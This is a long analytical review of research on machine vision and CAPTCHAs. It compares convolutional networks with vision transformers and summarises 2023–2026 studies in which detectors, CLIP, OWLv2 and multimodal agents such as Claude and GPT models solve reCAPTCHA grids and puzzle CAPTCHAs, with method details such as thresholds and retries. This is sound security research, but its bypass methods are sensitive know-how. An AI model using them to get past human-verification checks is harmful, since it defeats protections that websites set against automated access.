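Geirhos and colleagues found that a CLIP model built on ResNet-50 did "astonishingly" badly on their distorted pictures, and concluded that CLIP's training method and the transformer worked well only in combination. This finding and that of Radford and colleagues can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Geirhos and colleagues compared plain accuracy on artificial distortions, whereas Radford and colleagues used natural photographs and allowed for each model's ordinary accuracy. The result from Geirhos and colleagues is the best evidence in these studies that the transformer itself contributed something.

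### What the transformer made easier

Smith and colleagues saw no strong evidence that transformers are more accurate, but they concede that transformers may be more practical because similar components can process both images and text, which matters a great deal for multimodal models. Transformers also suit training with hidden patches, which they can skip. A convolutional network's filters are designed for a complete grid, so missing patches leave holes that need special treatment.

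*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) describes a transformer pre-trained on about 4 billion images, with over 70 times as many weights as the large vision transformer of 2020. It scored clearly higher on ObjectNet than a 4-billion-weight predecessor, even though ImageNet scores had stopped rising. None of the comparisons above includes a convolutional network of that size, so they can't show whether one would have done as well.

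Convolutional networks did better in one 2026 comparison and vision transformers in another. *InGuard* (2026) describes a filter that detects unsafe pictures while an image generator is still producing them. With 50,000 training examples, the ConvNeXt versions scored between 91.4% and 92.1% on a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms, while the vision transformers scored about 85%. Training each network further on another model's outputs removed most of the gap. *Vision-Language Model-Based Phase-OTDR Event Classification* (2026) compared how well the image networks of several CLIP models recognised disturbances along an optical fibre. With 128 examples of each kind of event, every vision transformer beat every ResNet.

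These results fit the older pattern. The networks in *InGuard* were pre-trained only on ImageNet, where convolutional networks do well, while the CLIP models were trained on hundreds of millions of images or more. But the second study compared transformers with old ResNets, and its two best models were also its largest transformers. Neither study used street photographs, and neither overturns the results of 2022 and 2023.

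### Shape and texture

A more accurate network may not recognise objects as people do. One test uses pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. A network's shape bias is the share of its shape or texture answers that match the shape. If its answer is "cat" 30 times, "elephant" 60 times and something else 10 times, its shape bias is 30/90, or 33%.

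People score 96%, and most networks score 20% to 30%. The 22-billion-weight transformer reached 87%, the highest score recorded for a machine at the time. It differed from ordinary networks in architecture, size and data, so we can't tell which of these was responsible for its score.

Other studies suggest that shape bias depends mainly on how much of the picture each layer can take in at once. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) reports that a convolutional network with filters 31 positions wide had a higher shape bias than Swin, whose attention covers only small windows. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that CLIP models with a ResNet had a much lower shape bias than any vision transformer tested, which suggests that training on captions is not enough to produce a high shape bias. Increasing model size didn't reliably raise shape bias either. In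 one family of CLIP models, going from 5 billion to 8 billion weights raised accuracy but lowered shape bias.

A high shape bias does not guarantee robustness. Geirhos and colleagues found that the more strongly a network had trained against adversarial examples, the more it relied on shape. Yet the strongest training of this kind lowered accuracy on their distorted pictures from 54.5% to 50.1%. The 22-billion-weight transformer also did badly at judging how similar two images look, another supposedly human skill. It scored 64.9 on a measure of agreement with people, the lowest of the models compared and barely above the 62.3 it scored before training.

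### Equal scores, different mistakes

Suppose a person and a network each name 80 of 100 pictures correctly. They may have missed the same 20 pictures or 20 entirely different ones, and the score of 80% would be the same. Error consistency measures the difference. It starts from the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong, and subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

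Chance agreement here is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If both miss the same 20 pictures, they agree on all 100 and error consistency is 1. If they share 4 mistakes, as chance would predict, error consistency is 0. If they share 8, they agree on 76 pictures and error consistency is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25.

In the Tübingen study, CLIP's error consistency with people was 0.281, the highest of all 52 networks. Noisy Student, the most accurate network, scored only 0.169, while an ordinary ResNet-50 that was 27 points less accurate scored 0.208. More robust networks made errors more like people's on only five of the seventeen picture sets, which included sketches and silhouettes. On sketches, a few networks trained on large collections agreed with people almost as much as people agreed with each other.

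The networks agreed with each other much more than with people, and how much they agreed with each other depended more on their training pictures than on their architecture. On sketches, a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer, both trained on ImageNet, had an error consistency of 0.67. Two ResNet-50s, one trained on ImageNet and the other on painted versions of it, had an error consistency of 0.44. The ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 matched the transformer more closely than it matched the other ResNet-50 on all five image sets for which Geirhos and colleagues give these figures, though on silhouettes only by 0.68 to 0.67. The researchers suspect that networks trained on the same pictures learn the same shortcuts.

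*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) calculated the margin of error for error consistency and found that the gap between people and machines is probably real, but that the measure is too noisy to rank one model above another. CLIP's lead over the next-best network (0.281 to 0.252) may therefore be due to chance, and the transformers' advantage in the second Tübingen regression (p = 0.02) needs the same caution.

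Newer models have not closed the gap. *LAION-C* (2025) used new kinds of distortion to test models trained on web-scale collections. Their error consistency with people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45, which the paper interprets as a sign that people and machines still behave quite differently.

Multimodal models differ from people in further ways. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) tested 19 of them at telling real faces from generated ones. The best matched people in their twenties and thirties in June 2026 and later overtook them. But some models favoured one answer more strongly than any person did, and giving them different practice pictures changed about a quarter of their verdicts.

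In principle, a website could exploit such differences by showing only pictures that people get right and networks get wrong. The similarity between networks would help, because a picture that defeats one will often defeat others. But attackers can train networks on such pictures, as Hossen and colleagues did with Google's blurred and noisy ones.

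## The image grids measured again, 2023 to 2026

Two large studies from 2023 found different levels of human performance on image grids, and whether machines have caught up depends partly on that performance.

### How often people pass

In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023), Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues had 1,400 online workers solve ten CAPTCHAs each, then compared the results with the best attacks other researchers had published.

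| Type of CAPTCHA | People: average time | People: accuracy | Programs: time | Programs: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA pictures | 15 to 26 s | 81% | 17.5 s | 85% |
| Pictures from hCaptcha, a rival service | 18 to 32 s | 71% to 81% | 14.9 s | 98% |
| Distorted text | 9 to 15 s | 50% to 84% | under 1 s | 99.8% |
| Sliding a puzzle piece into place | 28 to 30 s | unknown | 5.3 s | 96% |

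The team concluded that programs can beat people in both speed and accuracy on all these types. That conclusion is too strong for reCAPTCHA's pictures, where accuracy differs by four points and the times overlap. The program in that row is the YOLOv3 detector of Hossen and colleagues, whose own paper gives a slightly lower figure of 83.25%. The text figures are even harder to compare because the researchers had no answer key, so they counted how often at least two of three workers typed the same thing. When they ignored capitalization, agreement rose to between 73% and 93%.

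The workers may also have been a poor sample of people who need to get into a website. They were paid by the task, and in a follow-up study 30% of those who started gave up before the end.

*Dazed & Confused*, which shares two authors with that study, avoided these problems. For 13 months the researchers put reCAPTCHA on the pages where people at the University of California, Irvine created accounts or reset passwords. The 3,625 users needed the accounts and did not know about the study. They passed 1,890 image challenges and failed 143, an accuracy of 93%. They took 10.3 seconds on average.

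Google's dashboard also reports success rates for people by session. Of 9,538 sessions, 7,629 needed only the checkbox and the other 1,909 included pictures. Only 19 of all the sessions failed, so people eventually passed about 99% of those with pictures.

Most of these users were students, and most were close to the university's network, which helps explain their speed. They also had reCAPTCHA on its easiest setting, but this probably had little effect on accuracy, since the online workers scored about 81% on both the easiest and the hardest setting. Neither study had data on which visitors received pictures, so the times in both rest on the assumption that the slowest visits included pictures, and are less certain than the accuracy figures.

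At 85%, the same program did better than the online workers but worse than the students. The students are the better comparison for a website because they were ordinary visitors with a reason to finish. But Google decided what counted as a pass in both studies, and it may be more lenient with a familiar browser than with an unknown one.

### What "100%" meant in 2024

Plesner and colleagues reported that their program solved 100% of reCAPTCHA's challenges, compared with 68% to 71% in earlier work. They wrote that "we are now officially in the age beyond captchas". The 100% means that every session eventually ended in a pass. The upper end of the earlier range, 70.78% from the 2016 attack, is the share of individual challenges solved, so the two figures are not comparable.

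The program used two versions of YOLOv8, a later model from the same family as the detector Hossen and colleagues used. For grids of separate pictures, the team fine-tuned a classifier on about 14,000 labelled pictures of 13 kinds of object. The classifier gave each picture a probability for every kind, and the program selected the picture if the probability for the requested object was above 0.2.

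The classifier's first choice was right for 82.4% of test pictures. It recognised all the fire hydrants and 97% of the buses, but only 84% of the bridges. If its mistakes were independent, it would label all nine pictures in a grid correctly about 18% of the time. The real task is easier because the program only has to decide whether each picture shows the requested object, such as a bus, so confusing a bridge with stairs does no harm when looking for buses. The researchers did not report how many whole grids the program got right.

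For the four-by-four grid, they used a YOLOv8 model that outlines objects, without training it further, and selected every square that an outline touched. The model could recognize only nine of the 13 kinds of object. When Google asked for one of the others, such as stairs, the program skipped the challenge.

In one series of 100 visits, the program faced an average of 19.2 challenges per visit and a maximum of 91. In the last series, it faced 2.7 on average and never more than eight. Between the two, the researchers had changed what Google's risk scoring could observe about the visitor. They used the same image models in both, so better object recognition does not explain the drop. In a series before both of these, the program got stuck on one visit and the researchers stopped it after about 200 challenges, so the 100% figure does not cover everything they tried.

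They also compared the program with a person, who needed 3.5 challenges per visit on average, against the program's 2.7. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11), so the abstract says that people and programs need about the same number. This is weak evidence, because failing to find a significant difference does not show that there is none, and only one person was tested. That person also mostly received grids in which new pictures replace the selected ones, while the program mostly received the other two kinds.

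Plesner and colleagues mention transformers as a source of recent progress in vision, but they considered them computationally heavy and chose YOLOv8, a convolutional network, for its speed. So all three attacks that Liu and colleagues cite as evidence of what modern backbones can do relied on convolutional networks, and none of them tests the claim that vision transformers closed the gap.

### Pre-trained transformers take the test

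Better evidence for that claim exists, and some of the earliest concerns distorted text, which a few websites still used. By 2023 researchers had built a text reader around a masked autoencoder, which hides parts of an image and trains a vision transformer to fill them in. They cut each CAPTCHA into 140 patches and hid 60% of them, using 5,000 unlabelled images for each website's style of text. A second network then learned to read the characters with the help of 500 labelled images.

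The CAPTCHA reader solved between 90.7% and 99.7% of the CAPTCHAs on eight popular websites. Without the first stage, it could not learn the three hardest styles at all. The transformer had learned to guess a whole character from a fragment. Its mistakes were often plausible, such as restoring a half-hidden 3 as a 6.

Pre-training clearly helped here, but it used only a few thousand CAPTCHAs, far fewer images than the web-scale collections Liu and colleagues have in mind. Convolutional networks had already read Google's text CAPTCHAs with 99.8% accuracy ten years earlier. The main gain was that an attacker no longer needed a huge labelled collection.

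In *Seeing Through the Mask*, Jabary, Kuzhagaliyev and colleagues (2024) labelled 1,600 hCaptcha pictures by hand and ran several existing image classifiers on them. The best, a vision transformer trained on about 400 million captioned images, named 94.4% of the pictures correctly. ConvNeXt, the convolutional network modelled on transformers, also did well. Naming single pictures is easier than completing a grid, but the paper would have been a more relevant citation for Liu and colleagues than any of the three they used.

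The direct test on reCAPTCHA came in September 2026, seven months after their paper. Sivakorn and Gottlieb collected 1,000 challenges from live websites, and a human annotator marked the right answers. Of the challenges, 662 were grids of separate pictures and 338 were photographs divided into sixteen squares.

For the separate pictures, the program used CLIP to compare each picture with two phrases, such as "a photo of cars" and "a photo of something else", and subtracted the second similarity from the first. In one example, a picture of a car on a road scored 0.32 − 0.28 = 0.04 and a picture of a building scored 0.27 − 0.29 = −0.02. With a threshold of 0.02, the program selected only the car picture.

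The smallest version of CLIP, with 86 million weights, got 52% of the grids exactly right. A version with 304 million got 56%, and one with 632 million got 58%. The two larger versions also cut images into smaller patches, so size may not explain the whole improvement. The researchers call the method zero-shot because they trained nothing, but they chose one threshold per model using the same labelled challenges on which they report the scores. Adjusting a single number probably inflated the scores only a little.

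A score of 58% is far below what either group of people achieved in 2023, although the standard was stricter. If mistakes are independent, a program that gets 58% of nine-picture grids right judges about 94% of individual pictures correctly.

Sivakorn and Gottlieb attribute the 58% ceiling to pictures that show only a small part of the object, because it is unclear whether Google would count these as matches. Another of their results makes this explanation doubtful. They gave 200 of the same challenges to Claude Sonnet 5, a multimodal model from Anthropic, with written instructions to list the objects in each picture before deciding. It got 191 (95.5%) exactly right. No model could have matched the annotator so often if the answers were that ambiguous, so most of CLIP's errors must come from CLIP itself or from the crude way the program used it.

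The 95.5% is the best evidence so far that a machine can match people on the separate pictures. It is slightly above the university users' 93%, and the machine probably faced a harder standard. But the machine was slow, averaging 38 seconds per challenge, while the students' whole visits took about ten seconds.

On the photographs divided into squares, Claude Sonnet 5 got 101 of 200 right, or 50.5%. It rarely misidentified the object. Most wrong answers were off by one to three squares along the object's edge, or depended on whether a second motorcycle in the distance should count.

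Nobody gave these photographs to a second person, so the 50.5% can't show how far behind people the model is, or whether it is behind at all. Two careful people might disagree about a sliver of tyre in the corner of a square, and then neither would score anywhere near 100% against the other's answers.

Models have improved at this kind of grid. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* tested three models from 2025 on live challenges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 60% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 56% and GPT-5 in 28%. Agrawal's *Guilty until proven human* breaks the results down by type of grid. When an object extended over several squares, the three models succeeded in 0%, 2% and 1% of attempts. Claude Sonnet 5's 50.5% is a large increase within about a year, though part of it reflects an easier test. Claude Sonnet 5 only had to name the squares in saved images, whereas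 the earlier models had to operate a web page and pass Google's checks. Roundtable also sells bot detection, which gives it an interest in the subject.

### What the whole photograph adds

On the divided photographs, CLIP scored 12.7% when given isolated squares, while OWLv2 scored 43.5% when given the whole picture. The difference appears to show that seeing the surrounding context helps a model identify what is in each square.

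However, the whole photograph adds both the rest of the object and the scene around it. A strip of black rubber is easy to identify once the wheel and handlebars are visible, even with the street painted out. Only the scene is context in the sense that Liu and colleagues mean, and Sivakorn and Gottlieb's comparison can't separate its effect from that of the rest of the object.

The models differ too. A cleaner experiment would run OWLv2 on single squares, on whole photographs, and on photographs with everything except the object blanked out. Comparing the first two would measure how much the whole photograph helps, and comparing the last two would measure how much of that benefit comes from the scene around the object. Sivakorn and Gottlieb were studying security and had no reason to do this.

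CLIP's results suggest that cutting a picture into squares roughly doubles the error rate. By the calculation above, its 58% on nine separate pictures implies about 94% accuracy per picture, while its 12.7% on sixteen squares implies about 88% per square. These figures are approximate because the two sets show different photographs and errors tend to cluster around an object's edges.

The results also vary a great deal by object. This table leaves out three kinds that appeared in only eleven photographs between them.

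| Object | Photographs | CLIP, one square at a time | OWLv2, whole photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorcycles | 132 | 5.3% | 35.6% |
| Bicycles | 68 | 20.6% | 35.3% |
| Traffic lights | 49 | 12.2% | 65.3% |
| Buses | 33 | 27.3% | 72.7% |
| Crosswalks | 24 | 12.5% | 0% |
| Stairs | 21 | 9.5% | 61.9% |

OWLv2 failed on all 24 crosswalk photographs, even though it could process the entire road junction, a strong hint that a crosswalk is nearby. Sivakorn and Gottlieb suggest that it never detects crosswalks with confidence because they are flat patterns on the ground. The helpful scene did not make up for OWLv2's weak ability to recognise crosswalks. CLIP got three of the 24 right without any surroundings.

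Loose boxes were evidently not the main reason for OWLv2's low scores on bicycles and motorcycles, although rectangles fit their awkward shapes poorly. In one example, the box around a motorcycle covered 55% of a square that contained no part of the motorcycle, and the program wrongly selected it. But replacing the boxes with outlines from Segment Anything raised overall accuracy by only one or two percentage points, and separate thresholds for each object added only three to five. Loose boxes could still be the main problem if the outlines repeated the boxes' mistakes.

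### From single grids to whole visits

Sivakorn and Gottlieb then ran CLIP and OWLv2 together on live websites, allowing up to 20 challenges per visit. The program passed 463 of 500 sessions, or 92.6%. A typical successful session took three challenges and 57 seconds. People at the university passed about 99% of their sessions with pictures, typically in about eight seconds.

Retries are one likely reason a program that gets about half of its grids right can pass nine visits in ten. Sivakorn and Gottlieb also argue that Google grades more leniently than they did, for example by accepting squares that show a motorcycle's rider. They may be right, but they did not test this by submitting deliberate mistakes, and elsewhere they describe exact grading as Google's own rule. When Hossen and colleagues submitted deliberate mistakes in 2019, Google rejected nearly all of them.

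The paper gives two explanations for the 37 failures, and they do not fit together well. One is that the program recognised the objects well enough, but Google's risk scoring still rated the sessions as suspicious, so the challenges kept coming. The other is that the failures came from the divided photographs, which OWLv2 handles badly. The researchers support the second explanation with success rates of 99.5% for sessions with only separate pictures and about 86% for sessions in which at least half of the challenges were divided photographs.

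Poor recognition alone is unlikely to explain the failures. If each try had an independent 43.5% chance and one success were enough, the program would fail 20 times in a row about once in 90,000 sessions, but it did so in 37 of 500. Something else must have contributed, such as a demand for several right answers or repeated requests for crosswalks, which OWLv2 never got right. Google may also send more divided photographs to visitors it already distrusts, in which case these photographs would be common in failed sessions without causing the failures.

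The table below lists convolutional networks that researchers trained for reCAPTCHA and vision transformers that they did not train for it. The percentages measure different things, so they should not be ranked against each other.

| Program | Type of network | Preparation | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, 2020 | Convolutional | Training on 6,900 pictures labelled for the task, plus a public collection | Live challenges passed, with a series of puzzles counted as one | 83.25% |
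| YOLOv8 classifier, 2024 | Convolutional | Training on about 14,000 labelled pictures | Single pictures given the right label out of 13 | 82.4% |
| YOLOv8, both models, 2024 | Convolutional | As above, with no extra training for outlines | Visits that ended in a pass, with no fixed limit on challenges | 100% |
| CLIP, 2026 | Vision transformer | Choosing one threshold | Saved grids of separate pictures exactly right | 58% |
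| OWLv2, 2026 | Vision transformer | Choosing two thresholds | Saved divided photographs exactly right | 43.5% |
| CLIP and OWLv2, 2026 | Vision transformer | As above | Visits that ended in a pass within 20 challenges | 92.6% |

The transformers' advantage over the trained convolutional networks was that they needed almost no preparation. CLIP and OWLv2 are free, accept any word, and took less than a second per challenge on an ordinary laptop. Nothing in these results suggests that the transformers were more accurate.

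So far this flexibility has mattered less than one might expect. Sivakorn and Gottlieb's 1,000 challenges covered 13 kinds of object, and five of those kinds made up over three quarters of the challenges. Plesner and colleagues had also counted 13, few enough for an attacker to gather labelled pictures of each.

The flexibility does mean that Google can no longer save the test by constantly changing the list of objects, which would have made attacks more expensive before these models existed. Now an attacker would only need to type the new object's name, as long as the model can recognise the object. A model can accept a word and still fail to find the object, as OWLv2's complete failure on crosswalks shows.

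### Covering the pictures with shapes

A website can also keep the same objects and make the pictures harder to process. Jabary and colleagues studied hCaptcha's technique of covering pictures with visible patterns. Adversarial examples often fool only the network they were designed for. A CAPTCHA can use much larger changes, because they can be visible as long as people still recognise the object.

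The researchers laid semi-transparent circles, diamonds, squares or a knitted pattern over ordinary photographs and tested networks of both types. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, on 128-by-128-pixel pictures, which they describe as a standard CAPTCHA size. Without the overlays, the four networks' accuracy ranged from 85% to 93%.

| Network | Type | Faint circles (20% opaque) | Strong circles (50%) | Faint diamonds (20%) | Strong diamonds (50%) |
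|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Convolutional | 63.5 | 80.1 | 42.9 | 86.9 |
| ConvNeXt | Convolutional | 29.2 | 83.2 | 14.1 | 60.6 |
| EVA02 | Vision transformer | 31.8 | 70.2 | 18.5 | 55.3 |
| ViT-H-14 | Vision transformer | 21.2 | 85.6 | 5.3 | 32.9 |

Strong circles made every network's accuracy collapse, with ViT-H-14 falling from 93% to under 8%. The faint patterns reduced accuracy much less in the newer networks than in the ResNet, and ViT-H-14 did best on diamonds. The networks also differ in size and training data, so these results don't isolate the effect of architecture. ConvNeXt did slightly better than EVA02 on both faint patterns, so the results don't simply favour transformers.

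The researchers conclude that "machines have not caught up with humans", but they did not test any humans, which they say someone should do. A photograph under half-opaque circles is harder for people to identify too, especially at 128 pixels, and the researchers measured picture quality with a formula, which can't replace asking people what they see. In laboratory tests by Geirhos and colleagues, the best networks were already more accurate than people on a range of distorted pictures, though people saw those pictures only briefly.

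Jabary and colleagues also did not fine-tune the networks on covered pictures, leaving this to later work. An attacker would certainly try it, since anyone can lay circles over labelled photographs and produce as many training examples as they like. Hossen and colleagues gained a lot from similar training when Google began blurring its pictures. A network can probably learn to ignore a regular pattern that people can easily ignore.

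An undergraduate thesis at Princeton, *Evaluating Google’s reCAPTCHA v2 Security Through Single-Category Object Detection* (2026), argues that Google's alterations to its images still offer some protection. It describes a YOLOv9 detector trained only on cars, using 8,638 pictures, and tested on 1,132 images from reCAPTCHA's car challenges. When the detector reported a car, it was right 96.8% of the time, but it found only 57.0% of the cars. The thesis infers that the alterations cause detectors to miss objects more than to misidentify them.

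If the misses were independent, such a detector would find all three cars in a grid only about 19% of the time. But the thesis may give Google too much credit. The detector did about equally well on ordinary pictures of cars, scoring 0.72 on a measure that combines both kinds of error, compared with 0.718 on reCAPTCHA's pictures. It made a different mix of errors on Google's pictures, which could be due to deliberate alterations or to small, grainy photographs unlike those it had trained on.

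Some distortions can still work against a trained model. The researchers who built the transformer for distorted text also looked for ways to stop it, and found that unpredictable backgrounds worked best. Adding them to Google's text cut the transformer's accuracy from 90.7% to 3%. Random backgrounds are harder to learn than a regular pattern of circles because they have no constant element to filter out. They may also make the text harder for people to read.

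All these defences are limited because they also make the test harder for people. In the 2023 study of online workers, hCaptcha's harder setting, which gave either harder pictures or more rounds, lowered people's accuracy from 81.4% to 70.6%. The published attack on hCaptcha that Searles and colleagues list was 98% accurate.

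## General multimodal models and the puzzles that still stop them, 2024 to 2026

A website can also change the task instead of degrading the pictures, for example by asking visitors to slide a puzzle piece into a gap or add up the spots on some dice. This used to be an easy defence, because a program that could find buses couldn't read dice, so an attacker had to train a new program for each kind of puzzle.

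A multimodal model weakens this defence because it can read the instruction as well as the picture. In August 2025 Teoh, Lin and colleagues presented a solver called Halligan in *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?*. It uses an existing multimodal model and needs no training on any particular puzzle. Halligan treats every puzzle as a search, in which the instruction sets the goal and the picture determines the possible answers. In a sliding puzzle, for example, the possible answers would be the slider's positions, and the goal would be to fit the piece into the gap.

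Halligan solved 60.7% of 2,600 challenges across 26 types. The researchers also ran it for 30 days on real websites' challenges that customers had sent to paid human solving services. It solved 70.6% of these, although it had not encountered them before. The live score may be higher because the mix of puzzles was different.

An average over many puzzle types can hide large differences between them. *MCA-Bench* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reported results for each of twenty types. The researchers fine-tuned a small multimodal model separately for each type, so their program was less general than Halligan. The table shows some of the results.

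| Puzzle | Fine-tuned model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Typing a distorted word | 98.5% | 84.0% |
| Answering a written sum | 98.5% | 97.0% |
| Choosing from a grid of nine pictures | 96.0% | 88.0% |
| Sliding a block into place | 36.0% | 74.0% |
| Rotating a picture into position | 28.0% | 76.0% |
| Arithmetic answered by clicking on a picture | 2.5% | 78.0% |
| Swapping pieces of a nine-piece jigsaw | 1.5% | 80.5% |

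Wu and colleagues attribute the lowest scores to physical interaction and multi-step reasoning. Physical interaction can't be the main reason, because the model scored much higher on the three slider puzzles (28% to 55%) than on its two worst puzzles, which needed only clicks. It seems to have had trouble combining the calculation with finding the right place in the picture. Arithmetic itself was not the obstacle, since the model solved nearly all the written sums.

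### How Bingo fell

*MCA-Bench* mostly tested whether a model could produce the right answer. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead tested GUI agents, multimodal models that operate a web page by clicking, dragging and typing. The researchers made 225 puzzles of 20 types and put them on a web page. People solved 93.3% of them, while the best agent, using OpenAI's o3, solved 40%. Agents using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved 25%.

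These figures from May 2025 are imprecise because each agent attempted each puzzle type only once. The 40% score for o3 represents eight puzzles out of twenty, so the model's true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 20% to 60%. The pattern across models is more informative, since all nine could pick out a named animal but none could add up dice or complete a sliding puzzle.

Only two of the nine solved Bingo, in which the user swaps two squares of a grid to complete a line. In early 2026, Liu and colleagues, most of whom had worked on *Open CaptchaWorld*, tested newer models, and the best solved 80% to 90% of the Bingo puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 picked the right animal every time.

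A recorded attempt by Claude Opus 4.5 suggests why Bingo became easy. The agent took a screenshot, wrote out the grid row by row, looked for a swap that would complete a line, and clicked the two squares. A grid of nine squares allows only 36 swaps, so a model that reads the grid accurately can check them all.

Liu and colleagues concluded that "static logic is no longer a bot-hard problem". That conclusion was too broad, because the leading models had continued to fail on other still-image puzzles from the same collection only a few months earlier.

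### Counting, pointing and clicking in order

In *COGNITION*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) identified which puzzles still stop general multimodal models. They tested seven model configurations on 378 puzzles of 18 types from a later release of *Open CaptchaWorld*. Each model received the picture and the instruction without using a browser, and returned an answer such as a number or a pair of coordinates.

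The models averaged 42.3% with the websites' own wording and 43.4% with instructions written for each puzzle. Eleven puzzle types, including animals, Bingo and matching pictures, scored above 40% on average. Wang and colleagues consider such types broken, since a program with a 40% success rate has a 78% chance of passing at least once in three independent tries.

Six types stayed below 20%:

- adding up dice
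- placing a dot at the end of a path
- clicking the largest area
- clicking icons in a given order
- matching a rotation
- selecting the squares that contain an object

GPT-5's written explanations suggest where it went wrong, though such explanations are not a reliable record of how a model reached its answer. In one dice puzzle, it stated the rule correctly and added the totals of the six panels correctly, but got 92 instead of 69. It had apparently misread individual dice, perhaps by counting their sides. In a path puzzle, it described following the path to its end and then chose the point (565, 895), when the right answer was (290, 235). The distance between them is

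√(275² + 660²) = 715 pixels

so this was no near miss. When asked to click icons in order, GPT-5 generally named the right order but gave positions that were 40 to 300 pixels off in one example.

Giving GPT-5 two solved examples raised its score from 0% to 50% on rotations and from 10% to 25% on ordered icons, but lowered it from 30% to 0% on selecting the squares that contained an object. In the four failures that Wang and colleagues examined, GPT-5 described a night-time street festival from the example picture instead of the picture it was meant to search. It had confused the two pictures, so the 0% is a poor measure of its ability to find objects.

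The researchers then used these weaknesses to redesign the animal puzzle. Instead of choosing a picture of the animal, the user had to click within 15 pixels of each of its visible eyes. The number of eyes varied because some animals faced sideways. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 had scored above 95% on the original puzzle, and Gemini 2.5 Pro above 90%, but they solved none of the new ones. Models often clicked where a second eye would have been if the animal had faced forwards.

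The fall "from over 95% to 0%" reported in the abstract applies only to the models that did worst. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 23.3% and Qwen3-VL 20.0%. Given three independent tries, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would pass at least once about 55% of the time (1 − 0.767³). Wang and colleagues base their claim that the new version is easy for people on the argument that pointing at eyes comes naturally. That may be true with a mouse, but a finger on a phone could easily miss by 15 pixels.

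They also argue that their results show a limit on what any agent could do, because no tool can help a model that can't work out the right coordinates. But an agent in a browser can often check the page after each action and correct mistakes. The researchers also left out purpose-built systems such as Oedipus, introduced in 2024, which divides a puzzle into smaller steps before giving it to a language model.

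By June 2026 the best agent could do much of what had stopped GPT-5. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten types of puzzle in a working interface. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 90%. It scored about 98% on aligning a slider or a jigsaw piece and 96.5% on clicking objects in natural images in order, but only 55.5% on clicking icons in order. The puzzles differed from those in *COGNITION*, so the difference in scores is not an exact measure of progress.

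Most models scored far below Claude Opus 4.6, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 35.4%. On harder versions of five of the puzzle types, with tighter tolerances and more confusing pictures, even Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 62%. *CaptchaAgent* (October 2026) still lists exact geometry, exact counting and ordered clicking as harder for the agents it evaluated, while puzzles about relations between objects are becoming easier to automate.

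### Puzzles chosen because a model failed them

Liu and colleagues designed 27 new types of puzzle, called Next-Gen CAPTCHAs, to restore the gap between human and machine performance. Solvers have to identify which cube a flat pattern would fold into, for example, or count the holes in some shapes. Other types use animation, such as a jigsaw with moving pieces. Programs can generate 25 of the types in practically unlimited numbers. People solved 98.8% of the puzzles. The best agent, using GPT-5.2, solved 5.9%, and the next best, using Gemini 3 Flash, solved 3.2%.

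Part of this gap comes from how the researchers chose the puzzles. They made about twenty trial puzzles of each candidate type and kept the type only if Gemini 3 Flash solved fewer than 30% of them while people solved more than 90% of a sample. This is a sensible way to build a defence, but the result can't measure models' general visual ability. But the other models also did badly, so the difficulty was not just due to a quirk of Gemini 3 Flash.

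The detailed scores also complicate the claim that still images no longer work as a barrier. GPT-5.2 attempted only 135 of the 519 puzzles, five of each of the 27 types, because running it was slow and expensive. Sixteen of the types use still images and do not depend on timing. GPT-5.2 solved eight of the 80 puzzles of these types and none of the 55 that used animation or timing.

GPT-5.2 therefore failed 90% of the still puzzles as well. These puzzles ask, for example, whether a shadow is physically possible, and Liu and colleagues could fairly reply that their claim was about recognising objects in scenes. In that case, they should limit the claim to naming and locating familiar objects, which is much narrower than "static visual perception".

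Some failures had little to do with vision. In one jigsaw puzzle, the agent pressed the submit button at its sixth step without having dragged a piece. In puzzles that require clicking red dots as they appear, Gemini 3 Flash solved 15% at first and all twenty after a written hint on how to approach them. It could evidently see and click the dots, but had been using the wrong method. This type accounts for nearly all of the rise in its overall score with hints, from 3.2% to 6.4%. Scores on most other types barely changed, which supports Liu and colleagues' view that the puzzles test more than knowing what to do.

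The software that connects a model to the browser may also matter, but the numbers are too small to estimate its effect. Claude Opus 4.5 solved none, two and six of the 135 puzzles with three different agent programs. In the main results, it solved four with the same setup that produced two here.

The 98.8% human score comes from people with a computing background, who had no time limit and took 31 seconds on average. The slowest type, which involves comparing views of a three-dimensional frame, took them two minutes. Eight people without that background solved 85.2%, and the oldest, who was between 80 and 90, solved 66.7%. By comparison, the university users of 2023 passed 93% of reCAPTCHA's picture challenges, in about ten seconds each. A website that adopted the new puzzles would probably turn away more programs, but also more real visitors.

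### A shape that exists only in motion

Several of the Next-Gen puzzles hide a shape that people can see only while the image is moving. For example, a screen might be filled with random dots, with those inside an area shaped like the letter A drifting left and the rest drifting right. The dots are the same size and equally dense in both areas, so any single frame looks like noise. When the dots move, people see the letter at once because human vision groups things that move together.

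The information is in the change between frames, as a row of four dots shows. Suppose the dots are at positions 10, 20, 30 and 40 in one frame and at 12, 18, 28 and 42 in the next. No shape is visible in either frame alone, but the differences are +2, −2, −2 and +2, so the two middle dots belong together.

*Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) presents a test of 600 puzzles built entirely on this principle. Each puzzle is a repeating three-second film with six possible answers. In a third of the films the dots form four characters of text, and in another third they form a rotating object such as a car. The rest show a human action, such as walking, as a few dots that follow the body's joints. In every film, a background of other moving dots hides the target.

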